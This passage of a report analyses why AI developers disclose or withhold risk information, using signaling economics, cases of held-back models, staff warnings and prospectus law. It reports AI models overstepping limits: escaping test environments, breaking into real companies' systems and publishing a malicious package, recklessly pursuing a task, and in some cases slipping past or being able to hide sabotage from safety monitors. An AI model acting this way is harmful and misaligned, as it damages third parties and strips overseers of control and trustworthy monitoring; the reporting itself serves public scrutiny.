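This example has a second stable outcome. If investors expect the $3 billion company to disclose, they pay only $1.5 billion for a company that stays silent, so the $3 billion company does better to disclose and keep $1.75 billion. What a company reveals can therefore depend on what readers expect. Smith proves that companies prefer the outcome with less disclosure. Here, it gives the three weakest companies $2 billion each instead of $1.5 billion, $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion, while the other two get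 the same either way. AI developers would likewise benefit if nobody expected them to disclose much, and one company's disclosure can pressure the others to disclose. OpenAI's release of its pretraining loss may have pressured Anthropic, which soon published its own.

Higher disclosure costs keep more companies silent. If every company value between $1 billion and $5 billion is equally likely, a company discloses only when its value exceeds $1 billion plus twice the cost of disclosure, so nobody discloses once that cost reaches $2 billion. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) explains that companies withhold precise figures less often than vague ones because withholding a precise figure does them more harm. AI companies have no agreed measure of how fast their research is going, which should make it easier for them to keep their own estimates private.

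*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers risk by describing the models they use for their own research. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy or tell rivals about a new training run long before the model comes out. Rivals who learned that a company was devoting more computing power to internal work might speed up their own. A company that admitted to letting models work with little supervision could also attract regulators' attention. Charnock and colleagues think developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing summaries, delaying disclosure, or giving the details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. They concede that this would not fully protect a company's reputation if its practices were alarming.

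How much disclosure hurts a company also depends on whether the news helps rivals. Smith points out that companies tend to disclose good news that discourages rivals, such as progress on a technology of their own, and to withhold good news that would encourage rivals to produce more. Rivals mostly learn from a high test score that they are behind, while a description of the training method helps them catch up. This would explain why developers write much more about what their models can do than about how they built them. A score can also help rivals by showing that something is possible, but they still have to work out how to do it.

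Companies also withhold facts that a rival could not use. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) seeks to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing future earnings. One explanation is that investors do not know whether the managers have the information. Suppose again that disclosure is free, and add five companies, worth an average of $3 billion each, that have never measured their value and cannot prove that they have not. The companies that know they are worth $1 billion and $2 billion can now stay silent, because investors cannot tell them apart from these five. The seven silent companies are worth $18 billion in total, so investors pay about $2.57 billion for each. The $3 billion company is still better off disclosing.

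In Dye's model, as Smith explains it, only companies with below-average news stay silent, but if disclosure costs enough, companies with above-average news can stay silent too. So the right inference from silence depends on its cause. Google has said that it keeps an internal capability index, so it could not credibly claim to have no figures if it stopped reporting them. But outsiders often don't know whether a developer has run a particular test, such as one that checks whether a model can deceive the systems that monitor it. If every developer had to run the same tests, a missing result would be much more suspicious.

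### Cheap talk and costly signals

Many claims that companies make about AI cannot be checked at the time. When such a claim also costs nothing to make, economists call it cheap talk, and its credibility depends on what the speaker wants. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can be informative but not precise if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. According to *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), the speaker can at best credibly say which of several ranges the truth falls in.

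Suppose the danger from an AI model is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants the strictness of its response to match. The company knows the true figure but wants a response that is 10 points milder. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would understate them, so the regulator cannot rely on them. The company can credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 70, and the regulator responds at 35 or 85, the middle of each range. A company whose model is at exactly 70 wants a response of 60, which is equally far from both. Below 70 a company prefers the milder response, and above 70 it prefers the stricter one, so it has nothing to gain by lying. If the company wanted a response at least 25 points milder, the regulator could learn nothing from what it said.

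Anthropic's risk ratings, such as "very low" and "low", are similarly coarse. Anthropic may use them because readers would not believe anything more exact, but a careful company that was unsure of the risk would also avoid exact figures.

A costly signal is an action that is credible because a company would not benefit from taking it if its message were untrue. The idea comes from Michael Spence. Milgrom recounts that in 1973 Spence treated higher education as a way for talented workers to show their talent to employers. Suppose a degree raises a person's lifetime pay by $100,000 and costs a talented student $60,000 in money and effort, but a less talented one $120,000. Only the talented student gains from the degree, so employers can treat it as a sign of talent even if the courses teach nothing useful.

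A sacrifice signals a quality only if it is harder for those who lack that quality, as a degree is harder for less talented students to earn. Limiting a model's release is weak evidence that the model is powerful or dangerous, because a company with a mediocre model gives up fewer sales by doing so. The size of a share offering can also be a signal, since owners who sell few shares keep more of their own wealth at risk. But *The Informational Content of Initial Public Offerings* (Gale and Stiglitz, 1989) finds that this signal weakens when insiders can sell again later.

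Letting outsiders look for faults is a better signal, because a company with many faults has more reason to refuse. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. The signal is weaker when the company can veto what the outsiders publish, as Anthropic could with METR's review of its August risk report.

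Readers can rely on some of AI developers' disclosures more than others. A score on a public test can be checked, so Grossman's argument applies to it. Most forecasts and statements of good intentions are cheap talk. Clark gave up nothing by estimating that an AI model would probably train its own successor by the end of 2028, and a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong. Risk ratings are also close to cheap talk when the evidence behind them is secret. Statements in a prospectus are further from cheap talk because they carry a risk of lawsuits, though lawyers can hedge a forecast until it is almost impossible to prove false.

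### Several audiences at once

In the examples with investors, every company wants to look as valuable as possible, so good news and bad news are easy to tell apart. This is harder when an AI company finds that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous. The table lists plausible guesses, not measurements, of how the company might gain or lose depending on what each audience believes.

| Audience | Believes the model is dangerously powerful | Believes the model is ordinary |
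|---|---|---|
| Investors | Gain: they expect higher future sales | Loss: they value the company less |
| Customers | Gain if they want the ability, loss if they fear accidents or restrictions | Loss if a rival's model seems better |
| Regulators | Loss if they delay or restrict the model, gain if they write rules that the company favors | Gain: they have less reason to intervene |
| Courts | Loss if the finding shows that the company knew of a danger, gain if it shows that the company gave a warning | Loss if harm occurs and the company gave no warning |
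| Rivals | Loss if they work harder to catch up, gain if they give up | Gain if they relax, loss if they compete for its customers |

Farrell and Gibbons studied what happens when someone speaks to two audiences that respond separately. Suppose investors add $4 billion to a company's value if they believe its model is dangerously powerful. If the model is really ordinary, the company keeps only $2 billion of that, because customers soon find out. Regulators who believe the model is dangerous impose $3 billion in costs, whether or not they are right.

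If the company spoke only to investors, it would always call its model powerful, and if it spoke only to regulators, it would always call it ordinary, so neither audience would have reason to believe it. In public it has to say the same thing to both. A company with a powerful model gains $1 billion by saying so ($4 billion less $3 billion), while a company with an ordinary model would lose $1 billion by making the same claim ($2 billion less $3 billion). Both companies therefore tell the truth, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

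This honesty depends on how much regulators can cost the company. Every company would call its model powerful if regulation cost only $1 billion, and ordinary if it cost $5 billion. In this example, the public learns something from companies' statements only if regulation costs between $2 billion and $4 billion. People who argue that AI companies would never exaggerate the dangers of their products because doing so invites regulation are assuming that the cost of regulation is high.

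A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. In their example, a company would be honest with investors in private but not in public, where a rival considering entering the market would also hear. An AI company might similarly tell a regulator about a security weakness but leave it out of a public report. This is a good reason for the confidential reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend, although the public then has to trust the regulator to act on what it learns.

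Sometimes the company does best by saying nothing clear to anyone. Suppose investors already think the model is probably powerful enough to invest in, while regulators want firmer proof before they act. A company with a powerful model then gets the full $4 billion and pays nothing for regulation, whereas announcing the danger would leave it with $1 billion. Farrell and Gibbons describe a similar case, in which a boss keeps two candidates for one promotion at the firm by not telling either who will get it.

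During the inflation of the 1970s, many American companies kept an accounting method that raised both their reported profits and their tax bills. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that the companies accepted the higher taxes to impress the stock market. They note that reporting higher profits was not cheap talk, because a company's tax bill depended directly on the profit it reported.

Financing decisions can be hard to interpret for the same reason. Gertner and colleagues modeled a company whose financing contract is visible to both investors and a competitor. An earlier version of that work, *Simultaneous Signaling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1987), found that strong and weak companies often choose the same contract, so observers learn nothing from the choice. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, reports clear evidence from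 laboratory experiments that adding an audience changes what a speaker communicates. The experiments support the general idea, but they cannot show how an AI company weighs its investors against its regulators.

### Predictions for AI companies

If these models apply to AI companies, the companies will publish bold conclusions but little of the evidence behind them, because investors and the press respond mainly to the conclusions and rivals learn most from the evidence. For instance, a company might announce that its research has doubled in speed but withhold the staff numbers, computing power and raw scores needed to check the claim. OpenAI's loss curve is a partial counterexample, because the company released the actual figures.

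A company probably describes its technology differently to different audiences. It has reason to stress the technology's power to investors, and either the danger or its own safeguards to regulators, depending on the rules it wants. Anyone can compare an essay with a prospectus, so the company's statements will probably differ often in emphasis but rarely contradict each other outright. A fair test of this would compare statements on the same subject from about the same date, because a company may also change its wording after learning something new.

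Companies that are behind are likely to disclose less than companies that are ahead. This pattern is probably stronger for test scores than for estimates of how much AI speeds up research, because some readers welcome a slow pace. Google's report of no significant acceleration may have disappointed some investors, but it gave regulators less reason to worry.

Companies may also be more open about fairly impressive results than about the most extreme ones. Smith describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which an outsider becomes more likely to act against a company as its news gets better, so the company sometimes discloses only middling news. For an AI company, the outsider could be a regulator. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold is evidence against this prediction. But the evidence is weaker because the announcement was in a prospectus, where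 leaving out something so important could have led to lawsuits.

The models fit AI companies badly in some ways. The simplest ones assume that managers care only about the current share price. Smith notes that managers of ordinary companies disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. AI executives may also believe that their technology is dangerous. A warning that raises the company's value looks the same whether they wrote it out of conviction or for money. The motives are easier to tell apart when conviction and profit conflict, such as when a warning drives away customers or a company publishes a reassuring result just before it asks for stricter rules.

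The people within a company also influence what it discloses. Researchers write much of a system card, while lawyers write much of a prospectus, so the two can differ even if nobody planned it. Researchers who think that executives are hiding a danger can resign or go to the press, which makes hiding one riskier. Charnock and colleagues add that disclosure can reassure a company's own board and safety staff. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This gives them legal room to publish something that costs shareholders money, but does not specify how much to give up.

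Most of these models also assume that a company understands the information it has. But AI developers are often unsure how dangerous their systems are, and their tests can miss abilities that users discover later. A vague risk report may therefore be an attempt to satisfy both investors and regulators, or an honest account of what the company does not know.

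## Whether warnings of danger help to raise money

Many critics believe AI companies warn about their own technology because the warnings bring in money. Only a very powerful product could be as dangerous as the companies describe, so publicizing the danger also advertises the power. Investors who believe Claude may soon build its own successor will probably also believe it can do a lot of paid work. Such a warning may persuade people better than an ordinary advertisement, because the company seems to be speaking against its own interests. News organizations also spread it for free.

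### Who makes the charge

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (May 2026) makes the case at length. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. Seventeen days later the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic article calls the essay "a pitch deck too", arguing that investors also like to hear that a technology is the most important in history and that one company can be trusted with it. It also argues that Amodei's proposals, which included transparency laws and progressive taxation, were too modest for someone who really expected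 AI to destabilize civilization within a year or two.

Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, drew similar criticism from researchers. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that the company's figures on AI-written code showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Giansiracusa also doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train". In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the journalist Karl Bode called coverage of the essay "a lot of free marketing".

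Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, suspected a different motive. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, he called the two companies' talk of a possible slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" intended to address the public backlash against AI. On this view, the companies wanted to look responsible, which is a different aim from looking powerful, though a single essay could serve both.

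The computer scientist Cal Newport coined the term "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagined Ford publishing a slick report saying that it feared its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but could do nothing while less careful carmakers existed. He argued that AI companies should stop work immediately and try to stop everyone else if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

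Newport's argument leaves out the possibility that a company believes its technology is dangerous but builds it because it expects others to do so anyway and thinks the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for its own work. The reasoning may be wrong, and it is certainly convenient for the company, but someone can sincerely believe it.

The comparison with Ford is also flawed in a way that supports the critics' argument. Ford would lose sales by announcing that a truck could catch fire, because the defect is of no use to buyers. But the abilities that make an AI model dangerous are often ones customers want. A model that can find security flaws in software is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them.

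### The June 2026 sequence

Critics pointed to the dates of the events in the table, which begins with Clark's forecast about AI training its own successor. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* sets out most of these events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Axios reports Clark's forecast, and the Financial Times reports that Anthropic hopes to raise tens of billions of dollars |
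| 28 May | Anthropic announces that it has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion |
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially files for a share offering |
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* |
| 8 June | OpenAI confidentially files for a share offering and proposes an international body that could slow AI development |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 10 June | Amodei publishes an essay calling for binding regulation |

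The June essay cannot have raised the price investors paid in the $65 billion round, because the round ended at least a week before the essay came out. Investors also had an ordinary reason to pay a high price. Anthropic (2026) reported that its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $47 billion in May. The valuation was about 20 times that figure.

The essay might still have helped the share offering. When Anthropic (2026) announced the filing, it had not yet set the price or the number of shares, so publicity could still affect both. Anthropic also decided when to publish the essay and could have timed it with the offering in mind.

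But the closeness of the dates is weak evidence that fundraising prompted the warnings. If a company raises money, or takes a step toward doing so, every 120 days, and critics are suspicious of any warning within 30 days before or after, they will suspect about half of all warnings even if the company picks its publication dates at random. Anthropic raised money in February and May and filed in June, so most of its statements in the first half of 2026 came close to one of these events. Clark's May forecast, for example, came almost a month before the filing, which seems to be evidence against the filing having prompted the warnings, but it appeared on the same day as the report about new fundraising.

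If a company warns of danger around the time it raises money, better models could also explain both events. A company whose models improve quickly will earn more, which makes it a good time to raise money, and its researchers will have more to worry about. Internal messages about when to publish would be stronger evidence of a financial motive. So would a count showing that the company warns more often before it raises money than afterwards, as long as whoever made the count decided in advance what qualified as a warning.

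The Next Web made a better argument, that publishing research and calling for international coordination cost the companies nothing. In the same fortnight, they were spending money and effort on new models, share offerings and free usage to attract developers. The June statements were therefore weak evidence of the companies' concern, even if they were sincere. Holding back a model that customers would pay for could cost a company more.

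### Models that companies held back

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019, when it published only a small version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. It withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

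OpenAI had no commercial product, so it gave up no revenue by delaying GPT-2's release, and the decision got far more press than a research paper on text prediction normally would. The fears about GPT-2 itself turned out to be exaggerated, but the general worry was sounder, because later models did make convincing fake text cheap to produce. Critics still cite GPT-2 as the original case of a company advertising a model by calling it too dangerous to release.

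Anthropic made a similar decision on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

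These sums were small for Anthropic. By the following month its revenue was running at about $129 million a day, so the free usage was worth less than one day's sales. Anthropic probably gave up more in sales by not offering the model to everyone, but that amount is hard to estimate. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* points out that Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing customers, so it could not have served the whole market well. Limiting access also made it harder for rivals to copy the model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of doing this with earlier models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

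After the free usage ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, it charged $10 and $50, according to Low (2026). The restricted model cost 2.5 times as much, though it may also have cost more to run. A commentary that Low reposted agreed that Anthropic was right to take the danger seriously but called the restriction clever marketing, because "nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding".

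Good evidence supported the warning itself. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. It found another flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers fixed both flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary. Stratechery had compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but noted that the wolf eventually comes in the story, and supported giving defenders a head start.

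The US government later took the danger more seriously than Anthropic wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to them. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the company's reply, which said that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

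So Anthropic lost sales of its two newest models and had to argue publicly that a danger was small. This was a much clearer financial loss than any it suffered by restricting Mythos Preview. Talking about dangerous models is therefore commercially risky in a country whose government may act on such talk. Anthropic may still have hoped to profit from it, since marketing can backfire.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level in the company's safety framework. The rating means that Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page.

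OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, paused some training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. It did not say how much it lost in sales. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release on 3 September, two days after the warning, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers. Anyone who heard about the model on 1 September therefore waited only two days before they could pay for it. But OpenAI accepted a lasting reduction in quality. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

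The evidence for Astra's rating comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests, but an event in July makes the rating more credible. Earlier OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a test environment, then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but if weaker models could do this by accident, an attacker could plausibly do serious damage with a stronger one.

### Warnings from founders and staff

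Some of the people who run these companies were worried about AI before they had AI products to sell. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, before Anthropic existed, Amodei was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on preventing accidents with AI systems. People without an AI company to promote have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

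This makes it unlikely that the companies invented the danger for their share offerings. It is weaker evidence about why they publish a particular warning now, because someone who has believed something for ten years can still choose to repeat it when it helps to sell shares. Investors may also have favored founders who believed in the danger, since that belief implies that the technology will be enormously powerful.

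Some employees have given stronger warnings than their employers. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

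According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but someone trying to raise their value would be unlikely to accuse OpenAI of endangering everyone. Giving up money makes his sincerity more credible, but his forecast could still be wrong.

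Several of his former colleagues agreed with him in public. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than people does what people intend. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

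Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misaligned models that month was "low", but it covered only the models the company had, while Hubinger was forecasting what AI from any developer might do over ten years. The rating therefore does not contradict his estimates. Still, someone who read only the company's reports would not have learned that the head of its alignment science team was so worried.

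Saying publicly that AI developers don't know how to control their own products would be a strange way for staff to help sell shares. The posts also gave politicians a reason to intervene. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Axios described the AI companies as panicking about public opinion even before Coxon resigned, and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election.

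In June, Newport had suggested that the companies might be frightening people for money. In September, however, Newport accused them of "acting outside market interest" and guessed that they were pursuing superintelligence out of a quasi-religious belief that it would save or destroy the world. Newport thought the companies could abandon their riskiest AI agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue. If so, greed is a poor explanation for why they build the agents, and probably for why their staff fear the agents.

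Warnings are also an unreliable way to get attention. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post with one that Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in 2024. The two made nearly the same complaint, but Leike's got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about one million in two days. Lichtenberg attributed the difference partly to growing public anger about data centers, and partly to the way repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible.

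### Break-ins that Anthropic disclosed

A company that wanted only to impress investors would avoid publishing facts that made it look careless. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

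All three cases occurred during exercises in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realized that the company was real.

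Some observers saw even this as boasting. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrased Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." But Anthropic wrote that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex flaws. A company trying to show off its model's hacking skills would have left those details out.

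The July report was favorable to Anthropic in other ways. The company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, contrasted them with OpenAI's, and pointed out that its newest model had stopped by itself.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of this account. It had found a fourth break-in that its first search had missed, and had then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious. To explain Mythos 5's behavior, researchers restarted the session from various points and changed the evidence available to the model. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior unless it was unambiguous, in which case the model backed down. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless in pursuing its task and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The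 company regretted having relied on Claude's stated beliefs.

The newest model's decision to stop its attack may have been luck, because it usually carried on when the researchers reran the session from different points. Anthropic added that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as not real.

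The best evidence against the idea that Anthropic's risk disclosures are only marketing is that the company replaced a mild explanation with a worse one while preparing to sell shares. It had other reasons to be candid. A misleading account might have been exposed, because OpenAI had already made a public disclosure, the victims knew what had happened, and Anthropic had agreed to let METR investigate with wide access to transcripts and staff. But Anthropic had chosen to search for the incidents and to bring METR in.

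OpenAI made a smaller admission of the same kind when it released Astra. It told customers that the new model was harder to monitor than the previous one and could sometimes hide sabotage from the company's monitors when instructed to.

### Effects on investors, customers and hiring

None of this shows whether warnings help to raise money. The most direct evidence comes from Axios' interviews with analysts and investors two days after Coxon resigned, published in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, said the end of civilization did not generally come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that investors were focusing on revenue and that the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the series of meetings at which a company presents itself to investors. Axios added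 that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments may have to buy more of it to defend themselves.

Others were less relaxed. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some feared the White House would respond by taking a stake in the company, diluting the other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that wiped out much of the market value of CrowdStrike, a security company. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a writer joked that the possible end of civilization was "a doozy of a risk factor" for the lawyers to write up. These are a few people's opinions, and investors may not know what influences them.

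Economists would normally test this with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price just after an announcement with the change they would have expected anyway. If the shares rose 5% on a day when similar companies' shares rose 2%, economists would attribute the remaining 3 percentage points to the announcement. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June, so nobody could run this test on its own share price. Even a clear rise would have been ambiguous, because the essay contained both impressive figures about Claude's work and a warning about losing control, and investors might have liked the figures and ignored the warning. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some investors only the figures and others the figures with the warning, then asking each group what it would pay for shares.

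A reputation for caution may attract customers, but they object when precautions get in the way of their work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* credits Anthropic's popularity with businesses and developers partly to its reputation for safety, which "has clearly paid off", though those customers may just have liked the code Claude writes. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported in September that Anthropic had loosened its safeguards after customers complained about refusals, and that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often.

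Warnings may help most with hiring. Stratechery argued that Anthropic offers researchers the chance to build something godlike while seeing themselves as the people wise enough to handle the danger, and that OpenAI had lost a lot of talent to Anthropic in particular. This is plausible, but it is one commentator's interpretation, not a measurement. Coxon's resignation shows that the same beliefs can drive researchers away.

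### Sincere warnings that pay

Stratechery also believed that Anthropic means what it says about safety, even though its safety policies keep turning out to be good for business. A company may warn the public because its leaders are frightened, and investors may put in more money because the warning makes the technology sound powerful, without anyone having planned it. If investors prefer companies whose leaders expect AI to transform the world, the fastest-growing companies will tend to be led by people who sincerely believe it will. Anthropic's staff could therefore be afraid and their fear could also help the company raise money, so evidence for one does not disprove the other.

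Whether warnings help to raise money still affects how much readers can learn from them. Suppose a reader thinks a company's model is equally likely to be dangerous or ordinary. If 90% of companies with dangerous models issue a warning and only 10% of companies with ordinary models do, a warning should raise the reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 50% to 90%. If warnings raise so much money that 60% of companies with ordinary models issue them too, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 60%, even though the companies with dangerous models are just as sincere as before.

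## What a share offering makes a developer say

US law pushes nearly every company that sells shares to the public to list what might go wrong, so the presence of a warning in a prospectus reveals little about how worried the company is. The wording can reveal more, because investors can sue over a false or misleading statement and lawyers therefore choose each verb carefully. A change from "may" to "have" often deserves more attention than the warning around it.

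### Why prospectuses contain so many warnings

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, requires a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. The company must put each risk factor under its own heading and explain how it affects the company or the shares. This is why Anthropic's prospectus describes even a global catastrophe as a risk to its business.

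A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of destroying a company worth $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a lawyer would struggle to call that risk immaterial.

The SEC has tried to keep lists of risk factors short. Since 2020 it has discouraged companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and it has required a summary of up to two pages when the risk factors run past 15 pages. But companies still have a reason to write long lists, because adding a summary is a small burden compared with losing a lawsuit.

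Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 creates most of that legal danger. It covers the registration statement, the full filing that contains the prospectus. If the statement contains a material falsehood when it takes effect, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed it and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, or usually even that they read the document. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

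Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $50 and the price falls to $30 after buyers learn of a problem that the prospectus left out. The buyers can claim up to $20 a share, or $2 billion in total. If the company proves that $5 of the fall came from a general market drop, it owes $1.5 billion. If leaving out a warning raises the chance of such a loss by one percentage point, the omission costs the company $15 million on average, far more than a few hours of a lawyer's time. An unnecessary warning might put off some buyers, but they expect a long list and may skim it. The underwriters, of which Anthropic's prospectus named 22, have the same incentive to add warnings.

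Forecasts are riskier for the company. A 1995 law protects many companies from suits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they label the forecasts and add meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbor because investors know less about a company that has never reported to the public. Courts have a similar doctrine that specific warnings close to a forecast can keep it from being misleading, but this protection is less certain. Clark could tell a journalist that AI would probably train its own successor by the end of 2028, but if the company put that in a prospectus, a disappointed investor could challenge both the date and the probability.

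Companies can still be enthusiastic if they are vague enough. ABC News quotes Anthropic's prediction that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with more impact than electricity or the internet. Courts usually treat such claims as puffery, meaning they are too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. A prospectus therefore tends to combine sweeping optimism with long, specific warnings and few predictions that anyone could check.

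### Publicity before an offering

The law also restricts what a company says outside the prospectus. Before it publicly files a registration statement, it may not offer shares to the general public, and the SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the company. After filing, it may talk to investors, but its written sales material must meet the rules for a prospectus. If a company breaks these rules, buyers can demand their money back for up to a year. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering. The interview may have broken these rules, so Google added all of it to its prospectus.

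Some exceptions let a company keep operating normally. Rule 135 allows a bare notice that an offering is planned. Anthropic issued its 1 June announcement under this rule, which explains why it was so short and stated that it was "not an offer to sell securities". A company can also keep giving customers ordinary factual information, such as details of new products. Another rule protects statements a company makes more than 30 days before it files publicly, if they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them from circulating again during those 30 days.

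The June essay came out 144 days before Anthropic's public filing, and Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown 44 days before. Both appear to fall outside the most sensitive period, so the rules probably did little to stop Anthropic from discussing the dangers of AI while it prepared to sell shares. They may even encourage a company to publish its boldest claims early and put later ones only in the prospectus.

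### Opinions and risks that have already happened

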